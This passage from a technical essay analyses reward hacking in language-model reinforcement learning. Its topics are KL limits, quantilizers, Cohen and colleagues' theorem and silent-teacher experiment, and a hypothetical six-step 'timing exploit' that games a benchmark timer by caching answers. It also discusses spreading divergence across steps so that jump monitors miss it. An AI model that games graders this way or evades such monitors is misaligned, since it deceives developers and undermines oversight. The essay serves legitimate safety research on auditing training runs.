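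The penalty may also matter less in practice than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments that compared using a penalty with stopping training early. At the same divergence, models trained with the penalty earned more of the flawed reward but no more of the reward the designers cared about. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for long reasoning have dropped the penalty because their developers consider it too conservative.

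### Limits on plans and limits on steps

A KL limit applies to an average, so a model can stay within it while concentrating its whole departure from the base model in one kind of behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that instead limits how much more likely any single outcome can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, calls it a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected reward, takes the best fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1%.

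Actions in the best fraction $q$ keep their relative base probabilities, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. This gives Taylor's guarantee that the expected amount of any harm the reward function fails to measure is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the system sampled from the base distribution.

If an "action" is a complete plan, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ carries out the timing exploit with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the base model is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. An ordinary KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow the exploit in about 38% of attempts, because the model could use almost all of the allowed divergence to make that one exploit more likely.

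Now suppose a quantilizer chooses each step separately, with the milder setting $q = 0.2$. The probability of each of the six steps can then rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The exploit can therefore reach a probability of

$$0.5^6 \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6%. The same setting applied to whole plans would cap it at 5 in a million, about 3,000 times lower. With $q = 0.1$ at each step, there would be no cap at all, since every step could become certain.

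A limit that looks strict for single steps is much weaker than the same limit on whole plans, because the allowed increases multiply along the chain. To guarantee the 1-in-10,000 cap while choosing one step at a time, the quantilizer would need a $q$ of at least 0.46 at each of the six steps, so it could discard little more than half of the options each time. For a sixty-step chain, it would need a $q$ of at least 0.93, which leaves almost no room for improvement on the base model.

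MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later proposal, extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy. However, it assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent. The timing exploit breaks that assumption because its steps are harmful only in combination.

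A developer can easily approximate whole-plan quantilizing with a language model by sampling 100 complete attempts from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. An exploit can be chosen only if it appears among the 100, so its probability is again at most about 1 in 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on this method, points out that the gain in ability is small for the computation used. It also argues that drawing more samples makes the system both more powerful and less safe. If the base model succeeds honestly only once in a million attempts, this method is no more likely to produce an honest success than an equally rare exploit.

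Another reader replied to the post that the guarantee also requires a limit on the hidden harm of each action. If the base distribution contains a very rare action that does enormous harm, the expected harm from that action may already be unacceptable, and multiplying it by 100 makes it worse. In the timing exploit, one misleading benchmark does only modest harm, so the guarantee is meaningful.

### When the base model imitates careful people

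The calculations so far have used the base model's true probabilities, but developers often care how close a system stays to the people whose behaviour the base model learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated.

Suppose the people being imitated never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability because it has too little data to rule the action out. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has a divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

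The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how its demonstrators choose actions. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program for it, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrators' actions. The agent maximizes a reward under a limit on its total divergence from this imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that near-maximal reward would be dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

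The proof starts from an event $E$ that has never happened. For every hypothesis about the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the longer hypothesis's weight stays a fixed fraction of the original's, however much data the imitator has seen. When $E$ happens, the imitator assigns at least that fraction of its probability to the reward-seeking behaviour.

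An agent can adopt the behaviour at a total cost, in bits, of less than

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good plan. The remaining term accounts for the product of the target reward $v$ and the imitator's probability $\xi$ for the history so far, which the search needs. The amount of departure required doesn't depend on how long the agent continues the behaviour. Until $E$ happens, the agent can imitate people and save its permitted departure for later.

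More training data does little to help. As simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but the paper proves that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem is less informative about small limits. A program of 100 ordinary characters takes 800 bits, or about 555 nats, and the code for a planner could easily be longer. The bound therefore doesn't show that a limit of 20 nats would fail. It matters because it stays fixed while the time the agent runs and the harm it could do can grow.

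### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model, in conversations between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward the more positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

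The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. It was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent never learned. They then built a hard limit on total KL into the agent, set at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The trained teachers learned to send empty messages. These tend to get empty replies from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript consisted of empty lines, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing to send them added very little divergence.

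GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. The researchers also trained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same limits on total divergence, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with the 10-nat limit and more frequent with the 20-nat limit. The researchers conclude that developers should track total divergence instead of the average per token.

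The experiment shows that a small total allowance can permit a large change in behaviour. An allowance of 10 nats would also permit the timing exploit in about 76% of attempts, if training found it. But the results come from one simple task, with three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. The researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because it had learned too little. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the researchers say they didn't confirm the part of their theory that links high reward with simple behaviour.

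### One switch or six steps

In the theorem, the agent makes one improbable switch and then follows a simple pattern that the imitator can easily predict. The timing exploit is a chain of ordinary steps with no such switch. In the original example, the agent uses 2.3 nats of the limit at each of six points, and no step reduces the amount needed for the next.

The version with a rare plan is closer to the silent teacher, because most of its divergence from the base model occurs when the agent adopts the plan. A monitor for sudden jumps in divergence would have a good chance of detecting this, but six moderate increases spread over thousands of tokens would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary changes in style.

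The route Cohen and colleagues describe also has a different cause, the imitator's uncertainty in a new situation. The timing exploit happens in a familiar kind of code repository, where the base model's probabilities may be accurate. If one in a million human programmers would take all six steps, a base model that imitated programmers perfectly would do so at the same rate, and reinforcement learning could make the exploit routine while departing from that model by about 13.8 nats.

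### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator, which averages the predictions of its hypotheses, with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

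This imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, as long as the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses. A limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators would never do something, the agent can't do it either. The proof shows that the true description is among the plausible hypotheses with high probability when the imitator keeps enough of them.

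This remedy addresses a base model's mistakes about what people do, so it would block the timing exploit only if the demonstrators never carry out the complete chain. If they do so once in a million attempts, perhaps without noticing the effect on the timer, the guarantee still allows the agent to make the chain common with a departure of 13.8 nats.

It also has practical drawbacks. Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test. Someone has to be available to answer requests for help, although the theory implies these become rarer over time. Staying close to human behaviour may also keep a system from performing as well as it could.

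That last drawback was the main objection in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commenter said that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another said they would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took intermediate steps they wouldn't take themselves. Reinforcement learning is useful partly because it finds such steps, so a limit strict enough to exclude every unfamiliar chain would exclude valuable ones too.

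Another approach is to build caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating the quality of unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without a penalty. These results concern learned judgements of text, so they don't show that the method would correct a faulty timer. The comparable precaution against the timing exploit is to time the function on new inputs, as some benchmarks already do.

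Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary of the whole attempt. This proposal is the most relevant to chains of ordinary steps, because a summary such as "stored the answers before the clock started" would be rare under the base model even though each tool call is ordinary. A separate limit of 1 nat on the distribution of summaries would keep the timing exploit below 10% of attempts, while leaving the model free to change its wording and style. The commenter did not report testing the idea, and it would depend on a summarizer that recognized what the six steps achieve together.

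## Whether such exploits count as outside the base model's support

The base model's "support" can mean four things, and which meaning we use determines whether training counts as adding the timing exploit or only making an existing behaviour more frequent.

### Four meanings of support

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so strict support includes everything a model could write, and no training could enlarge it. Some definitions of capability amount to the same thing. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Under ordinary sampling, that set contains every problem whose answer the agent can write within its turn limit, both before and after training. They report growth in a different set, the problems that the agents solved within 64 attempts of up to five turns.

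Empirical support depends on a cutoff. In the latest version of their paper, Wu and colleagues define empirical support for questions instead of single outputs. A question belongs to a model's empirical support if at least one of $n$ attempts, under stated sampling settings, passes the verifier, so whether it belongs depends partly on chance.

A trajectory has step support at a threshold $\delta$ if the base model gives each step a probability of at least $\delta$, given the steps before it. The timing exploit has step support at $\delta = 0.1$. A long trajectory can have step support at a high threshold and still be extremely rare. Whether a trajectory has step support also depends on how much of it counts as one step.

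Reachability depends on both the base model and the training process. A behaviour is reachable if the process raises its frequency above a stated cutoff in at least a stated share of training runs. The description of the process has to include the algorithm, the tasks, the reward function and the number of attempts.

### Sampling rules that create true zeros

Top-p sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to exactly zero, and it removes more of them at a low temperature. These rules can affect two equally rare chains very differently. The table compares three chains, each with a joint probability of one in a million, assuming that a single token decides each step.

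| Chain | Unaltered sampling | Top-p of 0.95 | Temperature of 0.6, then top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, each one of ten equal options | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Six steps at 0.1, each against one usual option at 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Five certain steps and one at one in a million | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p alone removes the chain with one very unlikely step but keeps both chains of ordinary steps. Adding the lower temperature also removes the chain in which the model usually picks another option at each step.

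Truncation therefore gives "outside the support" a literal meaning, but one that depends on the sampling settings as much as on the model. The best-known studies tested their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. A test meant to predict what training will find should use the training run's sampling settings, which often exclude fewer continuations.

### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gave the question its current form in 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR on mathematics. They also tested models for programming and for questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.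 On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

In one of the study's own training runs, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

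Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They collected 16 solutions from each model to each of two competition problems and calculated the perplexity of every solution under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own lower-perplexity solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude from this that the base model's distribution already contains these reasoning paths.

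That evidence is stronger for step support than for empirical support. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about $10^{-79}$, and a single one-in-a-million token would raise its perplexity only to about 1.22. Because perplexity is an average, it can be low even when a solution depends on one rare decision. It also doesn't measure how often the base model would succeed by any route.

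The counts of solved problems are better evidence. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. They claim that the base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which concerns empirical support at that budget. The timing exploit, with a probability of one in a million, is far outside that support.

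### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues made more attempts at each question and recorded which questions changed. In their main comparisons, they made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question, and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question on science, programming, logic and facts. For a separate set of generated puzzles called Reasoning Gym, the maximum number of attempts per puzzle ranged from 1,024 to 16,384.

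One of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, underwent unusually long reinforcement learning. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but never solved 175 that the base model did. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved 793. In all eight pairs of models compared this way, the trained model lost more questions than it gained overall. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the base model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for an earlier version of the trained model.

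Some of these changes must be due to chance. If two identical models each had a success rate of 1 in 8,192 on a question, there would be a 47% chance that only one of them solved it in 8,192 attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses, so training did make some solutions harder to sample.

Some puzzle types showed the opposite result. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that an earlier version of ProRL and its base model each solved.

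| Puzzle type | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | ProRL, 1,024 attempts | Base, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 36.6 | 34.5 (16,384) | 49.2 |
| Colouring graphs with 20 points | 0 | 88.1 | 40.6 | 100 | 90.1 (4,096) | 100 |
| Dice | 0 | 18 | 48 | 100 | 100 (8,192) | 100 |
| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 40 | 30 | 40 (1,024) | 30 |

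Training appears to add about half of the dice puzzles to the model's support when measured at 1,024 attempts, but this expansion disappears at 8,192, where the base model solves them all. The trained model's lead on the graph puzzles also seems to be disappearing as attempts increase, while on boxnet it is still about 15 points after 16,384 attempts.

Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lasting gains. One is that the base model can do each operation but rarely combines them all in one response, and rewarding complete successes makes the model combine them more reliably. The timing exploit would need this mechanism. The other is that the trained model had learned the answer format that the verifier expects. The researchers corrected for many format errors before scoring, but they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

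Their definition also doesn't cover new ways of solving a question, because it depends only on whether a model reaches an accepted answer. If training taught a model an entirely new chain of reasoning for a question that the base model occasionally solved in another way, the question would still count as preserved.

### Lucky answers

Accepting any correct answer creates a second problem when the number of attempts is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a more than 99.9% chance of producing a given answer at least once in 8,192 attempts. A score of 93.3% with that many attempts is therefore weak evidence that the base model can solve most of the problems by reasoning. A trained model that guesses less would score lower on this measure even if it could reason just as well.

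Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make this objection and propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

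Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 in less than 5% of attempts, and on 24 of those it reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once. The same was true of five out of six competition problems. These checks cover few problems, and a judge model makes its own mistakes, which matter more as the number of attempts grows. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain well why they also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

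### Cases where coverage grew

Several 2026 studies found clearer growth. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model it started from did not, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model did not. Chance can't plausibly explain a split that uneven. But the starting model was still catching up, with the gap narrowing from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts.

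In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for reducing a string to the right final letter. On the harder problems, a solution written with one rule per line did not fit in the 256 tokens available. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate on them was probably below 0.01%.

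After training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first became more reliable at applying single rules, then began applying several at once. For instance, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", combining the rules "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an all-or-nothing reward can lead to combinations of known steps that ordinary sampling doesn't find. The training also included easier problems that the base model sometimes solved, so rewards were available from the start.

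Growth and narrowing can both occur in one run. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that a trillion-parameter model's share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Experiments on composing skills and on agents with tools have also found growth in some settings. Reinforcement learning therefore sometimes expands empirical support, and coverage depends on the task, the stage of training and the number of attempts.

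### From correct answers to exploits

Studies of correct answers transfer only partly to exploits. Losing 175 questions and gaining 48 is a net loss of coverage, which matters to a developer who wants a more capable model. For a developer worried about exploits, the number of gains matters more than the net change, because one new exploit that earns a high reward can take over a training run.

The objection about lucky answers is also much weaker for exploits than for mathematics, where counting a wrong argument that reaches the right number by luck is a measurement error. When we look for exploits, we want to count undeserved rewards, because training reinforces whatever the reward function accepts. Plain pass@k with the flawed reward function is therefore a suitable measure, as long as the tester separates exploits from honest successes.

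Wen and colleagues prove a result that we can apply to exploits in the same way. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the verifier accepts an attempt with and without it. For large groups of attempts, the average advantage that GRPO gives to correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. Nothing in the algebra depends on the reasoning being correct. If we define $p$ as the share of attempts with an exploit, and the grader accepts every exploit but only 30% of other attempts, the same formula shows that GRPO reinforces the exploit. The assumption of large groups is important here, because an ordinary group almost never contains a one-in-a-million exploit.

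The rewriting experiment is more reassuring. Its reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution could exploit it by earning full reward with an invalid rewrite. Reinforcement learning still kept invalid rewrites rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, and that invalid rewrites were more common among the failures. An exploit that reliably earned the reward would be more common among the successes, so GRPO would reinforce it.

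Base models have seen a great deal of mathematics, which may leave less for reinforcement learning to add. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, newly solved questions made up 0.7% of the ProRL model's successes in mathematics and 3.6% in other domains. An exploit often depends on the details of one grader, which the base model has never seen, so results from mathematics may understate how often training produces something new.

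### Outside, because no feasible sample contains them

One position holds that claims about what a model can do should be testable by sampling it. The base model has only about a 1% chance of producing the timing exploit in ten thousand attempts. After training, the exploit turns up in almost any sample. By this standard, training added an observable ability, so the exploit was outside the base model's support. Wang and colleagues take this view of problems that a base model fails in a large sample. They call the gap between such a problem and the solutions the model can reach a "topological disconnection".

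The best objection is that the answer depends entirely on the cutoff we choose. Whether the dice puzzles were inside the same base model's support depends on whether we stop at 1,024 attempts or 8,192. We could avoid an arbitrary choice by setting the cutoff at the number of attempts in the training run, but when incomplete versions of an exploit earn some reward, the base model's chance of producing the full chain is a poor predictor of whether training will produce it.

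It is also tempting to conclude that training can't reach what is outside the support. An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues argued for this in the case of updates that only penalize failed attempts. Such updates can raise the probability of a response that nobody has sampled, because the probability taken from common tokens has to go somewhere. The proof shows that $K$ updates multiply the probability of a response of $T$ tokens by at most

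$$e^{2\eta T K},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The paper reasoned that any finite multiple of a negligible probability is still negligible. That holds in the limit as the starting probability goes to zero, but the timing exploit has a definite probability. If we treat each of its six steps as one token and set $\eta$ to 0.1, the bound after 12 updates is a factor of about 1.8 million, which is enough to turn one in a million into certainty. The bound doesn't show that the exploit will become common. It just doesn't rule this out.

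### Inside, because every step is available

The opposite position is that the timing exploit was already within the base model's support. At each point in the exploit, the base model takes the next step in one out of ten attempts, and reinforcement learning can raise the probability of steps that the model already samples. On this view, the chain needs no outside knowledge, and training only changed how often its steps occurred together.

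Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide some evidence for this picture. They let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's 19.3%. Using the base model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. Most of the gain from training therefore came from a small share of token choices, and the base model wrote everything else.

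The study doesn't show how improbable those choices were under the base model. A token that the base model doesn't rank first could have a probability of 0.4 or of one in a million. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per solution, and together these can be very improbable even though they make up a small share of the text.

The larger problem with this position is that it includes too much. If an agent has ten equally likely options at each of 60 steps, there are $10^{60}$ possible paths, all made of available steps, and a training run will visit almost none of them. Calling them all "inside" is only slightly more informative than strict support. A higher threshold would exclude more paths, but a threshold of 0.5 would also exclude the timing exploit, so the answer still depends on the choice of cutoff.

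The premise about training is also unreliable, because an available step may stay rare if it doesn't improve the chance of a reward and no other task teaches it.

### A budget and a training process instead of a verdict

The third position replaces the yes-or-no question with an estimate of how likely the exploit is to become common under specified training conditions. It holds that the same base model and exploit can lead to different outcomes. The timing exploit may become routine if training includes partial rewards or easier tasks that teach the steps, but may never emerge without them. It also holds that a label based only on the base model would be the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't use it to predict the outcome. A useful estimate would state the number of attempts, the sampling settings, the tasks and the reward function.

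Wu and colleagues show that an ideal update that multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor can move a question from below a cutoff to above it. Training can therefore expand empirical support while only reweighting existing responses, though the two sides of the debate often treat these as rival descriptions.

One objection is that developers can measure a sample of base-model attempts today, but can only forecast the outcome of a training process. Two runs with the same settings may differ by chance, and the only sure way to find out whether a process reaches an exploit is to run it. A vague forecast could also be less useful than a crude test that gives a definite result.

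This objection shows that reachability is hard to estimate, but it doesn't make the other two labels better predictors. Several inputs to the forecast can be measured before training, including the step probabilities and the rewards for incomplete versions of the exploit. For exploits, the third position is the most useful, provided that its supporters report those measurements rather than just saying that everything depends on the details.

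### Three test cases

The differences are easier to see if we compare the timing exploit with two other exploits.

The first is a combination lock with six ten-digit dials that opens for one arbitrary code and gives no sign when a single dial is right. Suppose that opening it gives the agent an undeserved reward. If the agent picks each digit at random, the step probabilities and the one-in-a-million joint probability match those of the timing exploit. Rewarding only the complete chain also gives the agent equally little guidance in both cases. But the agent can learn to cache results and save them to disk from honest tasks, whereas it can't learn an arbitrary code from them.

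The second is an exploit with five ordinary steps and one command that the base model would write only once in $10^{15}$ attempts at that point. Even if training made the five ordinary steps certain, no realistic run would contain the whole exploit.

| Exploit | Can 10,000 attempts find it? | Is every step available? | Can training reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exploit | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes, if incomplete versions earn rewards or other tasks teach the steps |
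| Combination lock | Almost certainly not | Yes | Only by luck, with millions of attempts at the same lock |
| Exploit with a missing step | No | No | Only if something supplies the step |

A sampling test puts all three outside the support. A step test separates the missing step from the other two, but it can't distinguish the timing exploit from the lock. That difference matters to a developer because training might well find the timing exploit but is unlikely to open the lock. A run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would open the lock about five times if every attempt faced the same one, but if each task had its own code, a code learned on one task would be useless on the next.

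Training on worked solutions can supply a step that the base model never takes. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model rarely fixed physics problem types that the model had never solved. For seven of eight such types, none of about 8,500 attempts earned a reward, so the attempts provided no training signal. The researchers then had the base model write solutions with the right formula in the prompt and trained it on those solutions with the formula removed. This warm-up added 33.1 percentage points, so the model could evidently complete the other steps once it had the formula.

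Demonstrations from another source can have a similar effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. When Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics dataset, training on worked solutions kept or increased the number of questions solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. A developer who adds demonstrations, documentation or informative error messages to training may supply a missing step and make possible any exploit that needs it.

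### Testing a base model before training

A developer who accepts the first position would sample the base model, but would need about three million attempts to detect the timing exploit reliably. Testing again during training could take far fewer attempts. If training on honest tasks had raised the probability of each step to 0.3, a second audit of ten thousand attempts would almost certainly find the exploit, possibly before it became common on the tasks with the loophole.

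Under the second position, a developer would test single steps by having the base model continue from each point in a suspected exploit. For the timing exploit, 600 short continuations would show each step about ten times, but someone has to think of the exploit first. The test would also flag the combination lock, so a developer who blocked every chain of available steps would spend most of their effort on exploits that training would never find.

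The third position adds tests of the training process. The developer can write incomplete versions of a suspected exploit by hand and run the grader on them, which requires no samples from the model. If a program with three of the six steps scores higher than one with none, training can reward partial progress toward the exploit. The developer can then check which other tasks reward the same steps, and whether any document, tool or demonstration supplies a step that the base model lacks.

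A short trial run can reveal exploits that nobody has thought of, because the developer can look for unexplained rises in reward and then read the transcripts. The trial should use the same reward function, tools, turn limit and sampling settings as the full run. If the steps of a suspected chain become more common during the trial, an audit of the original base model is already out of date.
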